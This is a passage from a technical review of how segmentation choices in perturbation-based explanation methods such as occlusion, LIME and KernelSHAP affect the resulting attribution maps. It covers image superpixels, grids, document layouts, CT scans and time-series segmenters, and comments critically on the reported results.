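No published study appears to isolate the effect of position by shifting the grid while keeping the window size, stride, replacement and model the same. Software often sets the grid's position without making this obvious. Captum, for example, always starts at the first pixel and may cut off the last window. With 50-pixel windows and no overlap on a 224-pixel image, the windows in the last column are only 24 pixels wide, so they hide less than full-sized windows.

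An option in the MATLAB function places either the centre or the corner of the first window at the corner of the image, and switching between the two moves the grid by half a window. With the default settings, half a window is about one stride, so most windows land close to where another window was before, and the changes are mainly at the edges. If the windows did not overlap, the same switch would produce the shift in the 20-point example.

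Two studies bear indirectly on window position. Sakowicz (2022), in *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods*, replaced the square grid of RISE with irregular cells around random points. He used many layouts because he expected the results to vary with the layout. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shifted 7,214 electrical waveforms by four samples in either direction, computed new occlusion maps and realigned them with the originals. The maps changed less under these shifts than under added noise or changes in amplitude. But the network also received the shifted signal, so the test does not separate the network's response to the shift from the effect of the windows. If the stride divides four, the windows also hide mostly the same parts of the waveform before and after the shift, so the test reveals little about position.

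Position may matter more for vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that these models classified partly hidden images much more accurately when the hidden squares were multiples of the model's 16-pixel patches. A 32-pixel window aligned with those patches hides four of them completely. If the window moves eight pixels horizontally and vertically, it hides one patch completely and parts of eight others. The study measured classification accuracy, not attribution maps, but a change in the model's output would also change the occlusion score.

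With half-overlapping windows, the effect of position can be checked without running the model again. In two dimensions, these windows form four non-overlapping grids, offset from one another by half a window horizontally, vertically or both. The MATLAB function can return the scores before enlarging them, and taking every second row and column separates the four grids. The grid's starting point matters little for that image if the same regions score highest in all four maps. The averaged map hides any differences between them.

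## How superpixels, grids and layout regions change image explanations

Occlusion maps use the same window shape in every image, whereas superpixels get their shape from the image. The choice of superpixel algorithm therefore determines which colour differences count as borders. Medical researchers use different algorithms. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* runs LIME on 50 SLIC regions. *An Explainable Multimodal Framework for Breast Ultrasound Report Generation Using Vision-Language Transformers* uses quickshift, and *XAI-CLIP* (2026) combines maps made with Felzenszwalb segmentation at three scales.

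### How four algorithms draw regions

**Quickshift** first estimates how densely other pixels surround each pixel in the space of colour and position:

$$P(x_i)=\sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Quickshift links each pixel to its nearest denser neighbour, then cuts every link longer than a set maximum to separate the regions. A larger kernel width σ smooths away small density peaks, and a longer maximum link joins more of them, so both lead to fewer and larger regions. With the same settings, a busy photograph gets more regions than a plain one.

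**SLIC** starts from k centres on a regular grid. In an image of N pixels, the centres are about S = √(N/k) pixels apart, which is 32 pixels for 49 centres in an image of 224 by 224. SLIC moves each centre to the pixel with the weakest colour change in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, so that no centre starts on an edge. It then assigns each pixel to the closest centre according to the distance

$$D=\sqrt{d_c^2+\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2m^2}$$

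where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels, and m is a compactness setting. Where the colour is uniform, d_c is zero and only position counts, so SLIC draws almost regular cells there.

**Felzenszwalb**, which Pedro Felzenszwalb and Daniel Huttenlocher published in 2004, starts with every pixel as its own region. It gives each pair of neighbouring pixels a weight w equal to their colour difference and goes through the pairs from the smallest weight to the largest. If the two pixels belong to different regions A and B, the algorithm merges these regions when

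$$w\le\min\left(\mathrm{Int}(A)+\frac{s}{|A|},\ \mathrm{Int}(B)+\frac{s}{|B|}\right)$$

Int(A) is the largest weight that the algorithm has accepted inside A so far, |A| is the number of pixels in A, and s is the scale setting. The term s/|A| lets small regions merge easily, and it shrinks as they grow. A larger s therefore gives larger regions, but the number of regions still depends on the image. For example, an evenly colored sky can become one huge region next to dozens of tiny ones.

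**Compact watershed** treats colour change as height, so edges in the picture become ridges. The user places markers, and a pool spreads from each one, covering the lowest ground first. The pools meet at the ridges, and the lines where they meet become the region borders. In ordinary watershed, a pool can spread far across flat ground. The compact version adds a penalty for distance from the marker, which keeps the regions similar in size.

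| Algorithm | What sets the number of regions | Typical regions |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | Kernel width and maximum link length, indirectly | Irregular, varied in size |
| SLIC | Requested number of centres, approximately | Fairly compact, similar in size |
| Felzenszwalb | Scale, indirectly | Very irregular, from tiny to huge |
| Compact watershed | Number of markers | Compact, similar in size |

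### Equal numbers of regions on tumour tissue

One of the earliest comparisons kept the number of regions equal across segmentation algorithms. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases*, Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2019) used LIME to explain two networks that detect tumour tissue in microscope images of 96 by 96 pixels. Quickshift offers the least control over the number of regions, so they tuned SLIC and Felzenszwalb to match it. They kept only images on which all three algorithms produced the same number, usually between 20 and 40. With 10,000 masks per explanation, scores differed between repeated runs by about 0.001 or less on average, while the highest scores were typically between 0.5 and 0.9. Any larger difference between the maps must therefore come from where the algorithms drew the region borders.

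In most images, the most important area was roughly the same with all three algorithms. Scores tended to be lowest with SLIC. The maps differed most when tumour tissue of one texture filled the image. Every region then scored low with SLIC and quickshift, but Felzenszwalb sometimes joined nearly all the tissue into one region, which often scored above 0.95.

The earlier model of an object in pieces predicts this result if the network can recognise the tumour from any part of it. The low SLIC scores therefore did not mean that the network ignored the tissue.

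Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues also used square grids with between 9 and 576 cells. The map from the finest grid, whose cells were 4 pixels wide, was almost blank. They judged all these maps by eye after examining about forty images, so they reported no figure for how often the algorithms disagreed.

### Overlap with regions that people marked

Three months later, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) made such a comparison quantitatively in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*. They trained a ResNet-50 network to recognise malaria in images of single blood cells, and it reached a test accuracy of 96.4%. They selected 100 infected cells with one visible sign of the parasite and marked that sign by hand. The network classified 85 of these cells correctly. For each one, they compared the marked area with LIME's highest-scoring superpixel, using the Jaccard index.

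| Algorithm | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default settings | 0.523 | 0.215 |
| Felzenszwalb, tuned | 0.856 | 0.183 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.888 | 0.055 |
| SLIC, tuned | 0.964 | 0.012 |
| Compact watershed, tuned | 0.979 | 0.006 |

Tuning made a bigger difference than the choice of algorithm. It raised quickshift's overlap by 0.37, while the best and worst tuned algorithms differed by only 0.12. The tuned overlaps are probably higher than they would be on new images, because Schallner and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest average overlap for this case. They also did not report how many superpixels each algorithm produced, so the effects of number and shape can't be separated.

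The highest values are hard to believe as ordinary Jaccard indices. A superpixel algorithm does not use the marked outline, so an overlap of 0.979 with almost no variation across 85 cells would be remarkable. The calculation may also have counted pixels outside both areas as agreement. If the parasite fills 3% of an image and the chosen superpixel fills a different 3%, the Jaccard index is 0, but the two areas agree on 94% of the pixels. Such a score would be biased towards algorithms that produce small regions.

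Even if the values are right, they measure agreement with a person, not faithfulness to the network, which might rely on something next to the parasite. The study shows that, with the same network and image, changing the superpixels can change which part of a cell LIME ranks as most important. It cannot establish that compact watershed is generally best, and Schallner and colleagues expect that method to do worse where the relevant features are large and uneven.

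### The segmenter against the scoring formula

Pihlgren and Främling separated the steps of the usual methods and recombined them into more than 300 pipelines. They explained the predictions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. They divided each photograph into regions using either a 7 by 7 grid or SLIC with 49 centres. The evaluation took almost a billion model runs.

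In this study, a method's name refers only to its formula for turning outputs into scores. RISE scores a segment by the average output when that segment is visible. Prediction Difference Analysis (PDA) subtracts the average output when the segment is hidden from the original output. LIME and SHAP fit their usual regressions. The table shows the average Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG) in per cent, where higher is better. "Per pixel" refers to the smooth masks described earlier, and the grid rows use the same Gaussian smoothing as the SLIC rows.

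| Regions and scores | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, per segment | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, per pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, per segment | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, per pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Replacing the grid with SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points when each segment gets one score. Switching a grid from segment scores to pixel scores adds 1.6 to 2.1. The best and worst formulas in any row differ by at most 1.3 points, so someone who uses LIME on a grid would gain more from changing the regions or smoothing the map than from changing the formula.

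The two improvements overlap, however, probably because both correct the same fault. With pixel scores, SLIC's advantage over the grid shrinks to between 1.0 and 1.6 points, about the same as the difference between formulas. With SLIC, smoothing adds only 0.5 to 0.8 points. A square cell on the edge of a dog gives the dog and the lawn the same score, and either a border along the outline or a gradual transition between cells can reduce that error.

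Sampling mattered much more than any of these choices. With 50 random masks, LIME and SHAP had an average SRG of 6.8, while PDA and RISE had 16.0. LIME and SHAP used regressions to estimate 49 scores and a constant from only 50 outputs, which made them extremely noisy, whereas PDA and RISE only took averages. With 400 random masks, all four formulas scored between 22.3 and 24.1. The choice of formula therefore makes little difference only if there are enough queries for the number of segments. The values in the table average over good and bad sampling schemes, so they do not measure how much SLIC would improve a well-sampled explanation.

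Pihlgren and Främling used about 49 regions throughout, which makes the comparison of shapes fairer but provides no evidence about the effect of the number of regions. They also kept the grid in one position, whereas the original RISE shifts it at random. They left out the shifts because the other formulas could not use them, but shifting might have reduced the grid's disadvantage. SRG measures average quality, so two segmentations can have a similar SRG and still produce quite different maps for a particular photograph.

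### Text boxes and grids on scanned documents

Colour borders are a weaker guide on a scanned page, where the sharpest edges are the outlines of letters. Telnoff and colleagues tested LIME on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories. They trained a ResNet-50 on it and explained the network's predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three similar-looking categories that it often confused.

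Besides quickshift and SLIC, they used text boxes from optical character recognition (OCR), a 4 by 4 grid, and combinations that keep the text boxes whole and divide the rest of the page with a grid. LIME replaced hidden regions with black. In the table, consistency is the Spearman correlation between repeated runs on the same regions, and R² measures the fit of LIME's surrogate. The last column is insertion minus deletion, which averages zero for a random ranking.

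| Regions | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Text boxes, one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
| Text boxes, 4×4 background | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
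| Text boxes, 10×10 background | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Text boxes, 20×10 background | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes, 30×10 background | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

Quickshift had the lowest consistency and the lowest insertion score. Its insertion score was almost as low as its deletion score, so its ranking was hardly better than a random one. The deletion score, for which lower is better, was apparently low because black patches on a white page disrupt the prediction in almost any order.

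Text boxes alone had the best insertion and deletion scores. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that the text drives the network's output, but adding a single background region to the same boxes worsened both scores, lowering insertion from 0.764 to 0.179 and raising deletion from 0.031 to 0.359. When only the boxes are segments, LIME cannot hide or score the background. These scores therefore depend on leaving the background out, as well as on drawing good boxes around the text.

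The paper's discussion gives a deletion score of 0.389 for the 4 by 4 grid and uses it to argue that coarse grids mix relevant content with background noise. However, the results table lists the score as 0.126, which is still worse than the 0.089 for SLIC, but by far less than the discussion implies.

The most consistent segmentations also tend to have few regions. The plain grid has 16, while SLIC produced at least 71 on one of the documents in a later test. Telnoff and colleagues found that consistency fell as the number of regions rose. This is clearest in the combined segmentations, which all contain the same text boxes and differ only in how fine the background grid is. As the grid becomes finer, consistency drops from 0.875 to 0.615, and with a 10 by 10 grid or finer it is lower than for SLIC. Much of the difference that the paper attributes to document structure could therefore come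 from the number of regions.

Segmenting a document into text boxes with a 10 by 10 background is about as consistent as using SLIC (0.763 against 0.792), and the difference between insertion and deletion is also similar (0.305 against 0.285). At this level of noise, regions that follow the layout have hardly any advantage.

R² also rises slightly from the 10 by 10 to the 30 by 10 background, although repeated runs agree less and less. It may rise only because the surrogate fits more of the noise in its own masks.

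The photograph and document studies seem to disagree about grids because they compared different things. Pihlgren and Främling gave the grid and SLIC about 49 regions each and measured faithfulness. In photographs, colour often changes at the edge of an object, so SLIC can separate the object from its surroundings where a grid mixes them. Telnoff and colleagues compared a 16-cell grid with a much finer SLIC segmentation. The grid's clearest advantage was in agreement between runs, which favours few regions whatever their shape. On blank paper, SLIC has no colour differences to follow, so it loses its main strength and draws almost regular cells. Near text it follows dark strokes, which may cut a word or number in two. The faithfulness results on documents are mixed, with the grid scoring better on insertion and SLIC on deletion.

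### The ID code that SLIC ranked low

Many RVL-CDIP documents carry an identification code that reveals their category. According to earlier research cited by Telnoff and colleagues, networks rely on these codes for 25% to 50% of their predictions, and accuracy drops substantially when the codes are covered. An explanation should reveal this shortcut, because a network that relies on the codes would fail on documents without them.

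Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. With text boxes as the regions, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, it ranked the code in the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71, so someone who looked only at the top five superpixels would have missed the shortcut.

According to the paper, SLIC dilutes the small code's score by merging it with the page around it. But merging alone should not change the score if the surrounding page contributes nothing, because hiding the merged region still hides the whole code. A border through the code is more harmful, because LIME then divides the score between the pieces. With 70 or more regions, sampling noise can also push a moderately important region far down the list. Hidden regions are replaced with black, so a larger region leaves a larger black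 patch, which may itself affect the output.

The test is one-sided because it evaluates SLIC only on documents where the text boxes ranked the code high. It gives no count of documents where SLIC ranked the code high and the text boxes did not. It also did not mask the code in the 15 documents to confirm that each prediction depended on it. Still, given the earlier evidence for the shortcut, the text boxes were probably right in many of these cases.

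### Organs and regular blocks in CT scans

In medical scans, software can draw regions along anatomical borders. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili and colleagues, 2026) explains a network that outlines the lymph nodes and spleen in CT scans for radiotherapy. It compares whole organs, regular three-dimensional blocks, and a hybrid that cuts the blocks along organ borders. Each explanation used about nine organs, or usually several hundred blocks or hybrid regions. KernelSHAP used 1,000 masks for the organs and 2,000 for the blocks and hybrid regions.

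They measured faithfulness as the gap between the results of removing the least relevant regions first and removing the most relevant regions first. This is the same idea as SRG, but they rescaled the gap for each scan. They filled hidden regions with the density of air, both when computing the explanation and when testing it.

| Output that KernelSHAP explains | Organs | Regular blocks | Hybrid |
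|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the original outline | 0.678 | 0.834 | 0.811 |
| Overlap with the original outline | 0.587 | 0.839 | 0.696 |
| Voxels added outside the original outline | 0.526 | 0.483 | 0.665 |

Regular blocks scored highest in the first two rows, but Brioso and colleagues warn that the comparison is not entirely fair. A block can contain part of the target itself, the spleen or a lymph node, and hiding what the network has to outline is bound to lower the output. The high score then shows that the network needs to see the target, which a doctor already knows, but it reveals little about which surrounding anatomy affects the outline.

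The hybrid did best in the third row, which covers what makes the network mark too much. A region that stays within one organ may separate the causes of such errors better than a block that crosses several. But the study covered only eight scans and did not have clinicians use the maps, and Brioso and colleagues call the trends preliminary.

### Satellite and tissue images

In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) tested the same explanation methods on five kinds of image and averaged the results over three networks. They ran KernelSHAP on 50 SLIC regions and on a simple division into bright and dark. They also tested two methods that compute Shapley-style scores over a tree of nested regions, one with rectangles and one with regions that follow the image. The table again shows insertion minus deletion.

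| Images | KernelSHAP, bright and dark | KernelSHAP, SLIC | Tree of rectangles | Tree of image-based regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.147 | 0.513 | 0.567 | 0.617 |
| Birds (Waterbirds) | 0.093 | 0.553 | 0.609 | 0.615 |
| Satellite (EuroSAT) | 0.015 | 0.252 | 0.299 | 0.303 |
| Galaxies (Galaxy10) | 0.376 | 0.638 | 0.760 | 0.737 |
| Tissue (TissueMNIST) | 0.030 | 0.288 | 0.409 | 0.313 |

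Dividing an image by brightness gave much worse results than SLIC on all five datasets. A division this coarse needs very few masks and should give almost the same scores on every run, so it illustrates how an explanation can be stable but not faithful.

Comparing the two tree columns is a cleaner test of shape. Borders that follow the image improved results on ImageNet, made almost no difference on birds and satellite images, and worsened results on tissue, so the advantage of colour-based borders on photographs does not extend to every kind of image. Even on ImageNet, the image-based tree had the lower insertion score, 0.792 against 0.847, and came out ahead only because its deletion score was much better.

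Prabhakaran and colleagues propose a method that gives KernelSHAP nested shapes of different sizes. It scored higher than both trees on four datasets and matched the rectangles on galaxies. In its heat map, each pixel's value is the sum of the scores of all shapes that contain it, so the map can rank pixels much more finely than one with 50 flat regions. This may explain some of the improvement.

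Satellite images have the same problem as the uniform tumour tissue. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, point out that a land-cover class such as farmland can fill most of a scene, so hiding one region leaves plenty of farmland visible. In one example, a black square over part of a field raised the network's confidence in "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99, and confidence was still 0.38 with most of the image hidden. Under these conditions, LIME gives all regions nearly equal scores. The researchers tested LIME only with 15 SLIC regions, but by their reasoning, cutting a field into more pieces would probably make the problem worse.

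### A finer grid changes the test as well

None of these comparisons varies only the number of regions. Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026) come closer in *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation*, where they compare grids of 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 cells on bird photographs. They score the red, green and blue channels of each cell separately, so the finer grid has 192 segments instead of 48, but the number of masks KernelSHAP uses rises only from 2,144 to 2,432.

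| Method | Insertion, 4×4 | Insertion, 8×8 | Deletion, 4×4 | Deletion, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.690 | 0.569 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| RISE | 0.711 | 0.743 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.652 | 0.522 | 0.026 | 0.015 |

With four times as many segments, the insertion score drops by 0.12 for KernelSHAP and by 0.13 for integrated gradients. KernelSHAP's drop could come from spreading a nearly fixed budget of random masks over more segments, but integrated gradients uses no random masks. Its pixel scores are the same for both segmentations, and Ma and colleagues only add them up within smaller cells and then restore smaller cells in the test. The change in the test could therefore account for all of KernelSHAP's drop. Deletion scores improve for all three methods, so whether smaller segments appear to help or hurt depends on which curve a researcher reports.

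## How cut points and segment lengths change time-series explanations

A single signal is ordered in time, so the positions of the cuts fully define its segmentation. Choosing these positions is hard because a signal rarely contains visible objects to follow. Most researchers use windows of equal length or an existing algorithm that finds moments when the signal changes, such as when a person stops walking and sits down.

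### How segmenters choose the cuts

To divide a series into equal windows, the user only has to choose the number of segments. If the series has L points and the user chooses n segments, each window gets L/n points, rounded up or down.

**Binary segmentation** gives every stretch of the series a cost C, such as the sum of its points' distances from their median. It places the first cut where the cost falls most:

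$$C(\text{whole})-C(\text{left})-C(\text{right})$$

The series 1, 1, 1, 1, 6, 6, 6, 6 has a cost of 20. A cut in the middle reduces the cost to 0. The algorithm then searches both halves in the same way until it has the requested number of cuts.

**Information gain segmentation** also works from the top down, but it maximises the loss of entropy, a measure of how mixed a stretch is:

$$H(S)-\sum_j\frac{|S_j|}{|S|}H(S_j)$$

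Here S is the whole series and the S_j are its segments. A good cut produces segments that are each more uniform than the whole series.

**ClaSP**, short for Classification Score Profile, trains a classifier for each possible cut to tell subsequences on the left from those on the right, and it places cuts where the classifier separates them best. It can therefore detect a change in rhythm even if the average level stays the same.

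**NNSegment** comes from LIMESegment, a 2022 version of LIME for time series. It divides the series into short windows and finds each window's nearest neighbour, the window most similar to it. If adjacent windows have different nearest neighbours, NNSegment places a cut at the beginning or end of the window.

*TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) adapts LIME to forecasting models and proposes several more segmenters. Two use the matrix profile, which records how far each subsequence is from its nearest neighbour in the series. Slope segmentation cuts where this distance changes most steeply, and bin segmentation joins points with similar distances. Another segmenter sorts the signal's values into levels and cuts whenever the level changes.

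TS-MULE's exponential windows don't depend on the signal. Their lengths grow as powers of e, so 72 time steps are split into windows of about 1, 2, 7, 20 and 42 steps. Schlegel and colleagues want to give the latest points more weight, but the last 42 steps share one score, so the explanation has the lowest resolution there.

None of these algorithms takes the explained model into account. *TSEXPLAIN* (2022), a method for explaining trends in aggregated data, criticises NNSegment and two other segmenters for relying only on visual shape. A segmenter's settings also affect its results. In the benchmark *TSB-SEG* (2026), the segmenter DynP scored 0.49 with default settings and 0.72 with tuned ones on the same collection of series, while ESPRESSO improved only from 0.48 to 0.52.

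Cuts that fit the signal well can even conceal what the model uses. In *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023) tried a segmenter that minimises the squared distance between each point and its segment's mean. They also used that mean as one of their replacement values. Together, these choices minimise the squared change to the input when all segments are hidden. In the series of four ones and four sixes, the segmenter cuts at the jump, and replacing either half with its mean changes nothing. Both halves score 0 even if the model relies entirely on the jump. A window across the jump could receive a nonzero score, because replacing it with its mean would smooth out the jump.

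### Signals with several channels

Many recordings have several channels, such as the three axes of an accelerometer. A recording with eight channels and ten windows has ten segments if each segment covers all the channels, but 80 if each channel has its own segments. Using 80 segments requires many more queries for the same level of noise.

Researchers who use ClaSP and NNSegment in explanations usually segment each channel separately, so the channels can have different borders and different numbers of segments. This helps if events happen at different times in different channels, but a pattern that the model detects only across several channels is split across several segments, and KernelSHAP divides its effect among them.

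### Eight segmenters on five datasets

The broadest comparison is *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, by Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues. They tested equal windows, ClaSP, NNSegment, binary segmentation, information gain and three other segmenters. Greedy Gaussian segmentation looks for stretches that each fit a normal distribution well. Bottom-up segmentation starts with many short pieces and merges neighbours. Kernel change-point detection transforms the signal and looks for shifts in the mean, although the linear kernel in this study leaves the signal essentially unchanged.

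| Dataset | Signal | Channels | Points per channel | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | Hand position | 1 | 150 | 2 |
| UWAVE | Hand acceleration | 3 | 315 | 8 |
| EOG | Eye movement | 2 | 1,250 | 12 |
| Kepler light curves | Brightness of stars | 1 | 4,767 | 7 |
| Military Press | Body positions during an exercise | 8 | 161 | 4 |

The four classifiers were a ResNet, a random forest, MiniRocket and QUANT. MiniRocket applies many small filters to the signal and feeds the results to a linear model. QUANT uses quantiles of the signal over fixed intervals. The researchers hid segments by replacing them with either zeros or the average training series. They tested the Shapley values with InterpretTime and AUC Difference. They kept the default settings for every segmenter except ClaSP, which found only one segment when run with its default period length.

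For most pairs of dataset and classifier, the scores varied little across segmenters, replacement values and test settings. Papadeas and colleagues conclude that equal-length windows are usually the best choice, since the other segmenters take longer and improve the explanations only marginally, if at all.

They also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method. This is plausible, because the number affects the sampling noise and how an interaction is shared. But none of the reported experiments varies the number while keeping the method fixed, so the study provides little direct evidence for this conclusion.

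Variation was much larger for MiniRocket on GunPoint and Military Press, and for the ResNet on the Kepler curves, than for the other pairs. For MiniRocket, the explanation's replacement values seem to be the main cause. Using the average series instead of zeros gave a better AUC Difference with every segmenter on both GunPoint and Military Press.

InterpretTime's result favoring zeros on GunPoint may not be reliable. With explanations based on the average series, replacing more points first lowered the classifier's accuracy slightly and then raised it again. Papadeas and colleagues suspect this happened because they did not train the classifier on noisy data. InterpretTime's original procedure includes that step, but they left it out because it reduced the accuracy of classifiers other than neural networks.

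### Uneven segments on the Kepler light curves

On the Kepler curves, binary segmentation, information gain and greedy Gaussian segmentation produced a mixture of very long and very short segments. Papadeas and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy, which in its usual form is

$$-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\ell_j}{L}\log\frac{\ell_j}{L}$$

for n segments with lengths ℓ_j in a series of L points. Equal segments give a value of 1. If 100 points form one segment of 91 points and nine of a single point, the value is 0.22.

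The unevenness probably arises because these algorithms place a fixed number of cuts where the signal changes most. If a star's brightness is steady for most of the recording and then varies sharply, most of the cuts fall in the short active period.

With the ResNet, these three segmenters went from the lowest F-scores to the highest when the replacement values changed. They apparently also scored highest when the explanation still used zeros and only the test changed, from Gaussian noise to the global mean, but their lead was smaller than with the average series.

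Papadeas and colleagues attribute the reversal to the short segments. The mean of a few points can be far from the mean of the whole series, so replacing them with the global mean can change the input a lot. On the same data, most segmenters had very similar AUC Difference scores. Only greedy Gaussian segmentation and NNSegment scored slightly better, and only when the explanation used zeros as replacement values. We therefore can't tell from the F-scores alone whether uneven segments are better or worse for these curves.

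### Dividing scores by segment length

When segments differ in length, the method of converting their scores to point scores also matters. Papadeas and colleagues divided each segment's Shapley value by the segment's length instead of copying the full value to every point. This improved InterpretTime's AUCSE in most cases. The gains were largest for ClaSP, binary segmentation, greedy Gaussian segmentation and information gain, and for the EOG and Kepler datasets, where the lengths were most uneven. Equal windows showed almost no gain, as expected.

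The result supports dividing each segment's attribution by its length whenever a test removes points and the segments differ in length, because a larger effect per removed point gives a better score on such a test.

### Robust explanations or similar cuts

Papadeas and colleagues partly attribute the success of equal windows to the other methods often producing very similar segmentations, except on the Kepler curves. The low variation is therefore weak evidence of how explanations change with substantially different cuts. If eight algorithms place their borders in nearly the same positions, the resulting explanations should be similar even for a very sensitive model.

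The Kepler curves are a better test of robustness. The ResNet's F-scores on them depended strongly on the segmenter. The study does not report unusual variation for the other three classifiers, which received the same uneven segments, so their explanations may have been more robust. However, the study compares quality scores, and different attribution maps can have similar scores.

TS-MULE found much larger differences between segmenters. Schlegel and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring points with zeros and divided the change in forecast error by the change from replacing random points. A ratio above 1 is better than random. On traffic data with 72 time steps, slope segmentation had a ratio of 3.39 with a convolutional network and 9.29 with a recurrent one. The exponential windows had ratios of only 0.55 and 0.62.

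Bin segmentation uses overlapping windows, so a point can belong to two bins, and the rule for assigning it can affect the score. With the recurrent network, assigning such points to the lower bin gave a score of 7.38, and assigning them to the higher bin gave 2.68. Equal windows did well on air-quality data with only 24 steps, but slope segmentation did better on the longer traffic series.

Schlegel and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the results do not separate the effect of where the cuts fall from the effect of how many segments there are. The test selects points with scores above the 90th percentile, and the researchers noticed that the number of segments changes how many points it selects. Dividing by the random result corrects for this only roughly, because the forecast error may not grow in proportion to the number of replaced points.

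### Cuts based on dependence between channels

Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, let the data determine both the channel groups and the cuts. Their method measures how strongly each pair of channels depends on each other across the training set, including nonlinear dependence, and groups the channels accordingly. It then cuts each group separately where the distribution of its values shifts. For a possible cut between a left and a right stretch, it computes the maximum mean discrepancy,

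$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k}_{\text{left}}+\overline{k}_{\text{right}}-2\,\overline{k}_{\text{across}}$$

where each term is an average similarity between pairs of time points, either within one stretch or across the two. A high value means that points resemble others on their own side more than those on the opposite side. The method accepts a cut if the value is higher than expected from randomly shuffled data and both stretches reach a minimum length.

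The method had better deletion results than five other Shapley methods on four datasets. It also did best at recovering known patterns in synthetic data, but Kim and Park note that these patterns consisted of channel groups and time segments, which may favour their method.

A more useful experiment separates the effect of grouping from the effect of the cuts. It uses ETTm1, a dataset of seven variables from an electrical transformer, and measures how much the prediction error grows as the tester removes the highest-scoring values. A larger increase indicates a better explanation.

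| Channels | Cuts at distribution shifts | Equal windows, same number |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped by dependence | 25.86 | 23.25 |
| Each channel separate | 18.15 | 20.79 |

The data-driven cuts scored 2.6 points higher than equal windows when channels were grouped, but 2.6 points lower when channels were separate. Kim and Park discuss the gain but not the loss, even though the loss shows that cuts at distribution shifts are not better in general. The effect of grouping is also hard to isolate, since grouping reduced the average number of segments from 41 to 24.

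Kim and Park also varied the minimum segment length on ETTm1:

| Minimum length in time steps | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion result | 27.1 | 27.2 | 27.6 | 28.9 | 27.9 | 26.5 |

They conclude that the method is not very sensitive to this setting. The best and worst values differ by 2.4 points, or 9%, which is small compared with the differences between explanation methods but almost as large as the advantage of data-driven cuts over equal windows. The full method scored 25.9, 26.5 and 28.3 in three other experiments on this dataset, so differences of two or three points may have causes unrelated to the cuts.

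The sweep is also a mild test. With about six segments per channel group, the average segment had at least 16 steps, so a minimum length of 4 instead of 8 may have changed few of the borders.

In Kim and Park's stock-market example, dividing the scores by segment size changes which segment ranks first. Before a sharp fall in the S&P 500, the segments with the largest effects were two moving averages over seven days (−0.009) and the dollar index and oil price over five days (−0.006), followed by gold over five days (0.005). Dividing each score by the number of values in its segment gives about −0.0006 for the first two and 0.001 for gold, which then ranks first in absolute value. Kim and Park list the undivided scores in this example but divide them for their deletion tests.

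### Segments from learned shapes

*SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) starts from shapelets, short patterns that help to distinguish the classes. A small network learns the shapelets from the training data and measures how well each one matches the series at every position. Points where the match exceeds a threshold form a segment. The method then computes a Shapley value for each segment, hiding segments by replacing each with a straight line between its two ends.

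Changing the learned shapes, called shapelets, had a large effect. On heartbeat recordings, the researchers used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the highest scores matched the parts that experts had marked. SHAPEX reached 0.72 with its own shapelets but only 0.47 with shapelets from another algorithm, ShapeFormer, when the rest of the method stayed the same. On one synthetic dataset, the same change lowered the result from 0.81 to 0.25. The segments alone can therefore determine whether an explanation finds the relevant part of the signal.

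Huang and colleagues also replaced SHAPEX's learned segments with equal windows of several lengths on two real datasets, and the results got worse. This is consistent with the success of equal windows against change-point detectors, because those detectors don't use class labels, while SHAPEX learns its shapes from them.

SHAPEX learns shapes from the class labels rather than the explained model's predictions, so it can learn a shape that distinguishes the classes even when the model relies on a different feature. That feature may fall outside every segment. Agreement with expert markings does not rule this out.

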